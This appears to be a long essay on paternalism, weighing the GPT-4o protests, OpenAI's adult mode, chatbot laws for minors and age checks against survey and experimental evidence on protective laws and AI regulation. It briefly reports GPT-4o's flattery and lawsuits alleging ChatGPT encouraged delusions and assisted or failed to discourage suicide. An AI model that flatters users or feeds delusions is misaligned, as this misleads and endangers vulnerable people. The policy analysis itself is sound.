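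Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the first nine days in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model and 13% a practical dependence on it. One user compared OpenAI to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away" and telling the child that it doesn't know what it wants. The user was objecting to substituted judgement, almost exactly as Shiffrin describes it.

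Lai then tested whether people who complained of losing a choice also talked about rights. Among posts that mentioned lost choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, consent or a say in decisions, compared with 14.9% of the others. Nearly all the difference came from 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 of which also talked about rights. In the abstract, Lai calls the coercive loss of choice "a key catalyst" of the protest, but the data show only that the two kinds of language occurred together. Someone who says a company forced a change on them is already close to saying it violated their rights. The posts all used a protest hashtag and came from only 381 accounts.

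On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said newer models offered more control over warmth and tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. A petition to keep the model had more than 13,000 signatures by early February, according to the technology site PiunikaWeb (2026). The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust", but OpenAI removed the model on schedule.

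ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% of them is probably hundreds of thousands of people. ABATE succeeded in Pennsylvania with about 7,000 members. But a legislator may lose a seat over a small group that votes on one issue, whereas a company loses only the group's subscriptions. The protesters did better in August 2025, when the change surprised everyone and the replacement was unpopular.

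OpenAI said it wanted to simplify its product and concentrate on models that more people used. If that was true, neither withdrawal was paternalistic. Some users suspected other reasons. GPT-4o was known for flattery, and in April 2025 OpenAI had rolled back an update that made this worse. Fear of lawsuits over emotional dependence would have been a good reason to retire the model, but that does not prove it was OpenAI's reason.

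### Treating adults like adults

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults. He presented this as part of a principle to "treat adult users like adults" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*).

OpenAI delayed this "adult mode" twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed it, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI's spokesperson gave a different reason in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, saying that other work mattered more to more users and that the company still believed in treating adults like adults. In September 2026 the project still had no launch date, and ChatGPT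 still restricted erotica.

OpenAI also faced a technical obstacle, because it could not treat adults like adults until it could tell them apart from minors. Its age system mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would have given some 12 million of them access to erotica.

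### Pressure for more protection

Some users complained of too many limits, but state governments sued OpenAI for having too few. Eight state attorneys general sued on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

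The suits don't have to rely on hard paternalism. If a company misled customers about a danger, the customers never made an informed choice, and even Mill would let the state step in. But a company that fears such suits may make its product refuse more requests from everyone, including adults who understand it well.

California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, was among the first laws on companion chatbots. Operators must tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for conversations about suicide. For users they know are minors, they must also suggest a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. New York requires periodic reminders for adults too. Such a reminder interferes with an adult about as much as a dashboard light, which even Phyllis Schlafly did not mind,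 or the seat-belt chime that replaced the ignition interlock.

In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 and vetoed a stricter bill on the same day. The vetoed bill would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless operators could show that the product was not foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom worried that it might end up banning minors from using such tools altogether.

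The country's two largest school districts have gone further. In September 2026 New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). But schools already decide what children read and when they may talk, so the bans are poor evidence of how adults would react to limits on their own use.

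OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a separate version of ChatGPT, on 18 August 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that it does not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. It is also stricter about self-harm, eating disorders and dangerous activities. Parents can set hours in which it guides a student towards an answer instead of supplying one. Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families, tested it and found failures in five key areas, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

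The journalist Elgan (2026) argues in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that the version for teenagers proves OpenAI can switch off harmful features, and that the company leaves them on for adults because they are profitable. His argument is strongest for features that imply the chatbot has feelings. An adult who believes that a program loves him is mistaken, so correcting that belief would be soft paternalism. The argument is weaker for frank talk about dangerous hobbies, which many adults want and can handle.

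### Why children come first

Both parties support protecting minors from chatbots. In October 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors. Florida's attorney general, a Republican, was the first of nine attorneys general to sue OpenAI.

Part of the reason is that almost nobody thinks a 13-year-old's choices deserve the same respect as an adult's. Even the American Motorcyclist Association accepts helmet laws for minors. Conservatives can support a chatbot law because it defends parents' authority, and progressives because it checks large companies. The families of dead teenagers have also testified in Congress, much as bereaved relatives in MADD did for the drunk-driving rule. The companies would find it hard to argue publicly that children should have access to flirtatious chatbots.

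Unlike a helmet law for minors, a chatbot law for minors may considerably burden adults, because a company can't see who is typing. To treat minors differently, it must either check everyone's age or guess. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require companies to verify all users' ages and would not let them rely on a birth date users type in.

Estimating users' ages spares most adults from having to prove theirs, but it will misjudge some. If OpenAI's system estimates that someone is under 18, it puts them in the teenage version, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. Suppose a service has 100 million teenage users and 500 million adult users, and mistakes 12% of the teenagers for adults. It could catch more of them by treating users as teenagers whenever it was unsure. But if that misclassified even 3% of the adults, 15 million people would have to prove their age or put up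 with a product designed for children.

Proving one's age also puts privacy at risk. Altman acknowledged in September 2025 that asking adults for identification would compromise their privacy, though he thought the tradeoff worthwhile. The next month, the chat service Discord said a breach at a contractor might have exposed about 70,000 users' ID photos, many of which people had submitted to appeal decisions about their age. People tell chatbots about their health and marriages, so they have more reason than most web users to want to stay anonymous.

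American courts may not help adults who object to age checks. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check their visitors' ages. It held that the burden on adults was incidental to the protection of children. The Court has not said whether the same reasoning would apply to a different kind of service, such as a chatbot that also does people's tax returns.

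An age check is meant to protect children, so it is not paternalistic towards the adults who have to pass it. But an adult whom the system mistakes for a child gets a chatbot restricted for children, and he could understandably see that as paternalism.

### Annoyance and votes

Nobody appears to have shown that needless refusals turn people against AI regulation. Lai did not ask the GPT-4o protesters what they thought of any law, and the reports on Fable 5 describe anger at Anthropic, not at the government.

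Annoyance could also make people want more regulation. Some GPT-4o campaigners prepared a survey of users for state attorneys general, evidently hoping that officials would restrain OpenAI. A person who resents a company's power over a favourite product might well support a law limiting that power, such as one restricting how companies withdraw models.

A better test would compare the same people's views before and after they ran into a limit. When Anthropic updated its biology classifier in August 2026, for example, some users presumably began to get fallbacks on questions that had previously gone through, or stopped getting them on questions that had not. Researchers could have asked those users, and similar users who were unaffected, whether they supported particular laws. They would also need to ask whom the users blamed. Drivers wrote to Washington about the interlock because Washington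 had required it, but most people who dislike a chatbot's refusals have so far had only the company to blame.

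## Surveys on who accepts protective laws and AI regulation

*Many Americans Ambivalent Over Laws Aimed at Healthy Living* (Harris Interactive/HealthDay, 2012) reports a February 2012 online survey of 2,211 American adults, in which 82% supported requiring motorcycle riders to wear helmets and 7% strongly opposed it. Support had barely changed since Harris's 2001 poll. Two months after the 2012 survey, Michigan repealed its universal helmet law.

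Harris asked people about 14 measures. Seat belt laws had 86% support, limits on salt in packaged food had 68%, and a new tax on sugary soft drinks had 38%. Of the same people, 61% agreed that such laws were turning America into a "nanny state", and 81% agreed that people should be "free to make their own decisions, even if they suffer as a result".

If 86% supported seat belt laws and 81% thought people should be free to decide for themselves and suffer the consequences, at least 67% must have held both views. Humphrey Taylor, chairman of the Harris Poll, called the public "somewhat schizophrenic". Dworkin offers a kinder explanation, that fastening a belt takes away too little freedom to matter. It is also easy to agree with a broad statement about freedom that doesn't mention a particular law. Either way, people's dislike of the nanny state is weak evidence of whether they want to repeal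 any given rule.

### Which measures people accept

*Public acceptability of government intervention to change health-related behaviours* (Diepeveen, Ling and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 200 studies of attitudes to measures on smoking, alcohol, diet and exercise, but not road safety. People preferred rules for children to rules for adults. They also preferred measures that interfered less, even when those measures worked less well. In one poll, 82% supported labels on alcoholic drinks and 45% supported a minimum price, although only the minimum price had good evidence behind it.

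People were also more willing to accept intrusive measures against businesses than against individuals, much as Hart's respondents in 1978 preferred automatic protection in cars to belt laws. The Harris figures don't fully fit this pattern, since belt and helmet laws, which bind individuals, were more popular than salt limits, which bind manufacturers.

Familiarity may explain the exception. Diepeveen and colleagues found that measures generally became more acceptable once they were in force. Support for smoking bans rose after the bans began, and rose more among smokers than nonsmokers. Most Americans in 2012 had lived with seat belt laws for over 20 years, while salt limits were still mostly a proposal. But support for some alcohol controls fell over the years in Canada, the United States and Australia.

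Support for a rule also depends on whose behaviour it would change. In June 2013, when New York City was trying to limit the size of soft drinks, Gallup polled Americans on how they would vote on a similar law for restaurants. They opposed it by 69% to 30%, with 37% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans in favour. Yet *Give Me Liberty, And Give Me Government-Subsidized Broccoli* (Shute, 2013) reported a Harvard survey of 1,817 people in which 76% thought it good policy to stop people from buying sugary drinks with food stamps. Food stamps are public money, so the questions are not equivalent. Still, many Americans who would reject a limit on their own soft drinks apparently accept a limit on poorer people's.

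Many people who believe a precaution works still don't take it. Marist Poll's *Time Machine* describes a study for carmakers, reported in the *Los Angeles Times* in 1985, which found that 86% of Americans believed seat belts saved lives but only 41% used them. So at least 45% believed seat belts saved lives but didn't use them. The real number was probably higher, because people overstated how often they buckled up. More evidence about crashes would have done little to change these people's behaviour, since they already accepted that seat belts saved lives.

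### Targets and everyone else

*Free to choose or free to lose* (Lassen and Mahler, 2022) is the most detailed study of how the targets of paternalism feel about it. In 2014 a survey firm telephoned randomly chosen Danes who had held a job at some point between 1998 and 2004. About half responded, and the analysis used 5,411 of them. Interviewers mentioned the debate about how far the state should "decide over people's actions". They then asked whether the state should legislate to affect how much people smoke, whether they eat unhealthy food, whether they save for pensions, and whether they can take out interest-only mortgages. Answers ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

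Lassen and Mahler matched the answers to government records of each person's pension payments and loans, but relied on self-reports for smoking, height and weight. They avoided naming specific policies, such as a fat tax, because people might have judged those by the parties that proposed them.

About 60% of Danes disagreed with protective laws on smoking and 65% with such laws on unhealthy food, compared with 40% to 45% on pensions and mortgages. In all four areas, the people whose behaviour a law would try to change were more opposed than everyone else.

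The difference in opposition was much larger for smoking than for weight. After adjusting for age, sex, income, education and occupation, Lassen and Mahler found that people who had never smoked scored 0.93 points higher than smokers on the five-point scale. Each extra point of body mass index (BMI) lowered support for food laws by 0.016, so someone with a BMI of 35, which counts as obese, would score only 0.16 below someone with a BMI of 25. The sample averages imply that even people who had never smoked leaned slightly against a law, with a score of about 2.5.

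#### Why the targets object

Surveys have not consistently found that people who struggle with self-control are more favourable to paternalism. Smokers who had tried to quit were more favourable than other smokers, by about 0.3 points, but still well below people who had never smoked. Danes who found it hard to control their spending were hardly more favourable to financial rules than other Danes. Another Danish study, by the economist Koch and colleagues, found that people with good self-control were keener on restrictions and "sin taxes" than people who struggled with it. These results don't refute Dworkin's theory that rational people would agree in advance to some protective rules, because the surveys didn't measure what people would rationally agree to. But they suggest that a government can't expect much gratitude from the people it is trying to help.

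Lassen and Mahler also tested whether the targets were simply less patient or more willing to take risks, and found no support for either explanation. They suspect the targets value the freedom to choose for its own sake. To check, they asked about two nudges: displaying fruit and vegetables more prominently in supermarkets, and printing fat and sugar content in large letters. Heavier people were not significantly more opposed to either.

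This is weaker evidence that people value freedom than it may seem. In the Danish data, the estimated effect of weight on support for moving the fruit was about half its effect on support for food laws, but the margins of error were too wide to tell the two apart. The difference was clearer in the international survey that followed, but even a clear difference has another explanation. A large label does little to stop people from buying cake, so someone who cared only about being able to buy it would also mind a label less than a law.

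#### Why others approve

Danes who thought a general smoking ban would benefit smokers scored 0.77 points higher on acceptance of smoking laws than those who did not. This was the strongest explanation Lassen and Mahler tested. Concern about social costs had less than half the effect. People who thought smokers should pay their own hospital bills scored 0.33 points higher on smoking laws and 0.21 higher on food laws, but no higher on the two financial questions.

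The Danish results give some support to Jones and Bayer's case for being open about paternalism, because people who favoured such laws seemed to be motivated more by smokers' welfare than by the cost to taxpayers. However, people who already want a ban will naturally say that it helps smokers, so this belief may result from their support as much as cause it.

Education also had a large effect. Danes with a long higher education scored 0.45 points higher on support for smoking laws than those with only basic schooling, and 0.32 to 0.42 points higher in the other three areas. They were also less likely to be targets of these laws, except on mortgages. So the complaint that elites want to tell other people how to live has some truth, at least in Denmark. People who favoured redistribution were also more supportive of all four kinds of law.

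#### Other countries

In 2017 Lassen and Mahler surveyed nine democracies, with 5,000 respondents in the United States and 2,000 each in Canada, England, Spain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark. Here too, the people a law targeted were generally more opposed to it than others were. In every country except the United States, smokers who had not tried to quit were the group most opposed to smoking laws. France was an exception on food laws, because weight made no apparent difference to support for them there. Support again rose with education.

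In the Harvard survey, by contrast, people with obesity or diabetes did not object to programmes aimed at them, though the researchers had expected them to. Only smokers objected, perhaps because the programmes aimed at them targeted a behaviour and not a disease, as Shute reports. Some of the proposals also offered help, such as cheaper fruit and vegetables, which people seldom resent.

The surveys show strong opposition among smokers and little or none among overweight people. Motorcyclists are probably more like smokers, since a helmet law changes how they do something they enjoy. About half of them favoured universal helmet laws in the survey cited by the Congressional Research Service, about 30 percentage points below the support Harris found among all adults. The two surveys asked different questions, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

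### What Americans want done about AI

Most Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,980 people in October 2026, and 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate it (*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, 2026). In a Navigator Research survey the same month, 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Navigator is a progressive polling project, but its figure is the lower of the two.

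People also say they would accept some delay in AI development. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) reports that in a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly as a result. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

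#### Duties, release controls and limits on users

Large majorities of Americans support placing safety duties on AI developers. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, 89% supported making companies disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and the same share supported independent review before deployment. Support for letting the federal government block a risky system was 80%, about the same as for the helmet law. The lower support for blocking fits the finding by Diepeveen and colleagues that people prefer less intrusive measures, but the drop was only nine percentage points.

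Support for a requirement depends on how pollsters describe it. In June the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters about a "formal review process" for AI models before companies released them widely. According to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, 76% of Democrats, 64% of Republicans and 63% of independents supported it. These figures are well below the 89% that Verasight found for independent review, perhaps because Verasight mentioned only the most powerful systems, or because people trust independent reviewers more than a process that sounds bureaucratic.

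The Institute finished its poll on 11 June, the day before the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Verasight published its results on 13 July, after the models had returned. So a large majority still favoured the power to block a system soon after the government had in effect used such a power. But many respondents had probably not heard about the withdrawal, and probably few had lost a model they relied on.

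No comparable national poll appears to have covered the measures most likely to seem paternalistic, which are limits on adult users, such as a cap on hours with a companion chatbot or compulsory refusals of dangerous personal advice. Polls on other products don't help much in predicting support for these limits, because support ranged from 30% for the soft drink limit to 86% for seat belt laws. Support would probably depend on how many people imagined the limit affecting them. Most people asked about a company's safety tests can be sure that the requirement applies to somebody else.

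### Party, education and use

Majorities of both parties support AI regulation, but the gap between them varies from poll to poll. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found early in 2026 that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* gives the results by party. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in May what AI regulation should prioritize, most put protecting the public first.

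| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025, in Public Citizen | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Put protecting the public first | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026, in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram | Formal review before wide release | 76% | 64% | 12 |
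| Navigator Research, October 2026 | More regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, October 2026 | Government is doing too little to regulate AI | 86% | 68% | 18 |

Democrats and Republicans differ most when asked whether the government is doing enough, and much less when asked only what the rules should achieve. Trump was president at the time, so Democrats could say no to the first question partly to criticise him, and Republicans might say yes out of loyalty.

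These polls do not show that the parties are moving apart. On the two similar questions about whether the government is doing too little, the gap between the parties was 24 points early in the year and 18 in October, after the alarm of September. But different organisations ran the two surveys, so the smaller gap is not good evidence of convergence either. Measuring a trend would require the same pollster to repeat the same question.

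When the progressive group Demand Progress surveyed 2,257 likely voters in November 2025, AI regulation had not yet become an ordinary argument about big government. Its *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports that 71% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans worried more about too little regulation of AI than too much. On regulating business in general, 65% of Democrats worried more about too little regulation, while 61% of Republicans worried more about too much. Apparently many Republicans who are wary of regulation make an exception for AI.

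The parties disagree more about who should regulate AI. In the May Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. Confidence in the federal government seems to depend on which party is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively.

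Pollsters disagree about whether either party benefits from AI as an issue. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans thought either had an advantage in handling AI, while Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic lead among voters in September 2026. Voters may therefore have begun to associate AI regulation with a party, but most Republicans still say they want more of it.

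There is much less evidence about education. CBS News found in 2026 that majorities at every level of education doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, but people with those doubts may still want strict rules. In the Navigator Research poll, college-educated women were particularly anxious about AI, with 51% more anxious than hopeful, though anxious people don't necessarily support a law. These results don't show whether AI regulation appeals mainly to graduates, as paternalistic laws do in Denmark.

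#### Heavy users

Most of the heaviest AI users want more regulation, although they are slightly less favourable to it than average. They would be expected to oppose it most if AI users felt like its targets. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found that 73% of daily users thought the government was doing too little, compared with 77% of weekly users, 78% of monthly users, 84% of people who used AI less often, and 76% of non-users. In Navigator's poll, 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, as did 57% of people who said they loved the technology.

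These surveys show no gap between AI users and other people like the one between Danish smokers and other Danes. But the Danes were asked about laws that would change how much people smoke, while a rule about safety reports doesn't target someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes. The surveys show that using AI doesn't make people hostile to regulating the companies that make it, but not how users would react to a law that limited their own conversations.

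### Why popular laws fail

People can support a law in a survey without much thought, and most are more concerned about other issues. Navigator Research asked Americans to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. In December 2025 only 7% included AI. The share rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the fastest growth of any issue it tested. Even so, 61% chose inflation and the cost of living, 44% jobs and the economy, and 41% healthcare. A politician could therefore disappoint two-thirds of voters on AI regulation and reasonably expect most of them to base their votes on other issues.

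Polls measure only crudely how much people care. In the 2012 Harris survey, 57% strongly supported compulsory helmets and 7% strongly opposed them, so by that measure supporters cared far more than opponents. Yet the people who went to state capitals to lobby came from the 7%. Seven per cent of American adults was about 17 million people, and a lobby like ABATE needs only a tiny fraction of them to turn up.

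Vague wording also makes agreement look wider than it is. The Harris question, like the Michigan polls on "some kind of helmet rule", left unclear whether it meant all riders or only the young. "More regulation" of AI is even vaguer. It could mean safety tests for frontier models, protection for workers, or a ban on chatbots for children, and people who want one of these may not care about the others.

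Agreement weakens again when people have to choose a regulator. When Navigator Research asked respondents to pick the three they trusted most, 48% included independent experts, 33% a new federal agency, 21% the AI companies and 21% an international organisation, while 17% trusted none of those listed. Balara (2025) reported for Fox News that eight in ten voters in a December 2025 poll favoured careful development of AI but were divided over who should oversee it. Verasight found that 43% of adults thought industry-drafted regulations were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9% mainly to protect the public. A bill's supporters can therefore lose part of their majority when they say who will enforce it or who helped write it.

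Legislators who don't want to act can use these disagreements as an excuse. Voters who want regulation but object to a particular bill, agency or sponsor count as supporters in most polls, but they may do nothing to help the bill pass.

#### What changes in a campaign

People usually answer surveys about a law before they hear from its organised opponents. The Massachusetts seat belt law led in a summer survey but lost the vote in November 1986, partly because some supporters changed their minds and partly because the survey had missed people who resented the law. Polls about AI rules may also miss people who resent the rules.

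A poll also can't show who will give money, who will call a legislator, or whether supporters will keep paying attention through a dull year of committee hearings. Nor does it measure how people will react to an inconvenience they haven't yet experienced. For example, drivers could have told a pollster in 1972 that they wanted safer cars and then disconnected the seat-belt interlock two years later.

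Well-funded opponents can also try to change opinions during the campaign. Diepeveen and colleagues write that alcohol, tobacco and food companies invariably launch campaigns when a government plans rules that could reduce their sales. They add that researchers had rarely examined how stable public attitudes are under such pressure. Only one of the 200 studies they reviewed tested experimentally whether presenting a measure differently made it more acceptable.

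## Experiments on framing, sponsors and evidence

In a Danish survey, people who thought a smoking ban would benefit smokers were much more supportive of smoking laws. The survey could not show whether the belief caused the support or the reverse, but an experiment can. Researchers tell a randomly chosen half of the sample that a ban works, tell the rest nothing, and ask everyone the same question. Because the split is random, the two halves should be alike in age, party and smoking habits, apart from chance differences that shrink as the sample grows. If the half that got the message is more supportive, the message is probably the reason.

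These experiments often need large samples. If about half the public supports a law, an experiment needs roughly 2,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a message that adds four percentage points. With 250 people in each group, it can reliably detect only effects of about 12 points or more. A small experiment that finds no effect therefore doesn't show that a message is useless.

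### Informing people or restricting them

*Free to Fail?* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which more than 14,000 Americans made decisions that could affect a stranger's pay. In the first, 8,004 people each read about an online worker who was choosing between a certain $4 and a gamble with equal chances of $10 and nothing. The worker preferred the gamble only because he had misjudged the odds. Some participants could tell him the true odds, while others could take the choice away and give him the $4. The researchers carried out one in five of the participants' decisions.

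About 87% of those who could inform the worker did so, but only about 32% of those who could restrict him did. Either intervention would leave the worker with $4, so the difference came from the method. Participants who could restrict the worker could not inform him instead, so about two-thirds of them let him make a mistake rather than overrule him. The results were similar whether his mistake came from bad arithmetic or bad information.

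Bartling and colleagues call informing a soft intervention and restricting a hard one. Philosophers would call both soft paternalism, because the worker's choice was uninformed. In Mill's example, a soft paternalist grabs a man about to cross a damaged bridge when there is no way to warn him. Most of the Americans in the study would apparently not have stopped the worker, but he risked losing only $4, while the man at the bridge risked his life.

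The majority who opposed restricting the worker included both people who valued his freedom to choose and people who thought the gamble was better for him. In the second experiment, one group simply assigned him either the $4 or the gamble, and about 70% gave him the $4. The other 30% may have thought the gamble was the better deal because it pays $5 on average. The researchers estimate that 34.4% of Americans are "libertarian paternalists", who want people to get what they would prefer but won't take away their choice, and that 52.9% are "welfarists", who care only about the outcome. About a third of the welfarists thought the gamble was better for the worker, so they had no reason to interfere. Opponents of helmet laws also had different motives, with some defending the right to choose and others saying that helmets strain the neck.

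*Paternalistic preferences in the United States* (University of Bergen, 2025) reports that Republicans and other participants made very similar decisions about a worker's gamble, but Republicans were more sceptical of government restrictions when asked for their opinions. No government was involved in the gamble, so Republicans may object less to paternalism than to officials practising it.

*Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) describes experiments in which participants could impose an option on another person who faced a lottery, or leave that person free to decide. They intervened over 60% less often when the other person knew the odds. Ordinary people evidently draw something like the philosophers' line between soft and hard paternalism. This should help experienced motorcyclists argue against helmet laws, since they can say they know the risks, and it suggests that Pennsylvania was shrewd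 to exempt trained or experienced riders.

#### Taxes and bans

Americans seem more willing to accept coercion when it comes as public policy. Treger (2023), in *When do people accept government paternalism?*, asked a national US sample about coercive measures and nudges in several areas. People preferred taxes and bans to nudges for improving diets and reducing smoking. They had no clear preference on swimming pool safety or electric bicycle safety. They rejected coercion on retirement saving and on moral questions such as pornography and euthanasia.

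Treger's explanation is that bad health habits do serious and sometimes irreversible damage, and people who doubt their own willpower may welcome an obstacle to them. This resembles Dworkin's defence of protective rules, but Danish smokers who had tried to quit showed little gratitude for such obstacles.

An English experiment also contradicts her finding on health. In *Public acceptability of nudging and taxing*, Reynolds, Archer and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 7,058 people to read about one of 12 policies on alcohol, tobacco or snacks. Among those given no evidence about whether the policy worked, 78% accepted graphic warning labels, 57% accepted a tax and 47% accepted a ban on sales in corner shops. The order was the same for tobacco alone, at 89%, 74% and 62%. But English cigarette packets already had graphic warnings, and a ban only in corner shops may seem arbitrary. Results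 like these probably depend a good deal on which tax, ban or nudge the researchers choose.

Electric bicycles are the closest of Treger's examples to motorcycles, and Americans did not mind whether the government used coercion or a nudge to make riding them safer. This is some evidence that compulsion alone does not turn the public against a road safety measure.

*Paternalism Across the World*, by Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, summarises a later international experiment with about 60,000 people in 58 countries. In the design described in *Paternalistic Preferences Across the World* (Bartling et al., 2022), half the participants were to answer a question about government interventions that limit people's freedom to choose, and the other half a version about interventions that influence choices without limiting them. People generally preferred interventions that leave the choice open,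 but the gap varied widely and was larger in countries with more economic security and a stronger democratic history.

Law, Noland and Evans found that countries were more likely to pass seat belt and helmet laws as they became richer and more democratic, which looks like the opposite result. The two findings are compatible if people in rich democracies especially like information measures but still tolerate some compulsion. Legislators may also pass laws that voters like less than the alternatives.

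### The party behind a measure

People can come to associate a policy method with one political side within a few minutes. In *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017) described five nudges to 462 American adults and illustrated each with a randomly chosen example. One nudge was to tell people how others behave in the same situation. Some participants read that this could get more poor people to claim food assistance, and others that it could get more high earners to claim tax breaks. The researchers then asked everyone to set the example aside and judge the method in general.

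Participants did not manage to put the example aside. Liberals rated a method more favorably after a liberal example, and conservatives did so after a conservative one. The example changed very liberal participants' ratings by 0.62 standard deviations and very conservative participants' ratings by 0.26. A shift of 0.6 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of opinion to about the 73rd percentile. The ratings included how coercive and manipulative the method was, so people's politics affected how much coercion they saw in a technique that left everyone free to choose.

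The sponsor's name had a similar effect. Another 355 adults read about a law that encouraged employers to enrol workers automatically in pension plans but let workers opt out. Both the Bush and the Obama administrations had enforced the law, so the researchers could truthfully name either. Very liberal people rated automatic enrolment 0.51 standard deviations higher when the description named Obama rather than Bush, and very conservative people rated it 0.60 higher when it named Bush. This result was only just statistically significant.

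Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested 107 senior state and local officials and 48 mayors with liberal and conservative examples. The estimated effects at the ends of the political scale were even larger, between 0.73 and 1.00 standard deviations. Both samples were very small, and the result for the mayors was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Still, the results show no sign that experience in government keeps people from judging a method by its politics.

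When the researchers left out the examples and sponsors, liberals and conservatives rated the nudges about equally. People with libertarian views were somewhat less favourable, so principle had some influence. But when the researchers included an example, people's opinion of its purpose predicted their ratings about three times as strongly as their libertarianism did. Cornell argues that a law can be insulting whatever lawmakers intended. In these experiments, people's opinion of a measure's sponsors also affected how objectionable it seemed.

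Nudges restrict nobody, and few people had strong opinions about them beforehand. A motorcyclist who has spent 20 years fighting helmet laws would presumably not change his mind because a Republican proposed one. However, in *The public wants the government to protect them from themselves*, Treger found that sponsor cues also affected support for policies that include taxes and bans. Democrats and Republicans supported most of these policies at very similar levels when a legislator from their own party sponsored them. Treger reports that support dropped sharply when the sponsor came from the rival party, but gives no figure.

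Partisan cues can also reduce support for measures that have nothing to do with paternalism and don't threaten anyone's way of life. In two experiments, Ma and Miles (2025) varied which parties backed an imaginary American trade agreement. Support fell significantly when people heard that their own party opposed it or that the other party favoured it.

Treger's participants also became more supportive when they learned that most people backed a policy, even if the majority was only 55% to 65%. She concludes that the media should avoid exaggerating minority opinions. A hearing room full of bikers could also exaggerate a minority opinion, by making a widely popular helmet law look unpopular.

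### Evidence that a measure works

Safety campaigners usually rely on evidence, and in experiments it raises support slightly. Reynolds and colleagues gave some of their English participants no evidence, told others that research showed the policy would work, and told the rest that it would change the behaviour by 10%. Support was 60%, 63% and 65% respectively, and the difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant. A systematic review they cite, covering experiments on health, the environment, education and gun control, found that evidence of effectiveness raised support by about four percentage points and that evidence of ineffectiveness lowered it by a similar amount.

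Four points is small compared with the 31-point difference between warning labels and the corner-shop ban, and with the gap between Danes who thought a smoking ban would help smokers and Danes who did not. This may be partly because a single sentence only slightly changed how effective people thought a policy would be.

A few points can still decide a close vote. The first Massachusetts seat belt law received 46.3% of the vote in 1986, so another four points would have saved it. But its supporters had already publicised evidence that it worked, while opponents said it did not. If the review's figures apply, these two claims could have roughly cancelled each other out. A legislator or campaigner can cast doubt on a helmet law with a single study like the one from Florida.

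### Shifting the blame to companies

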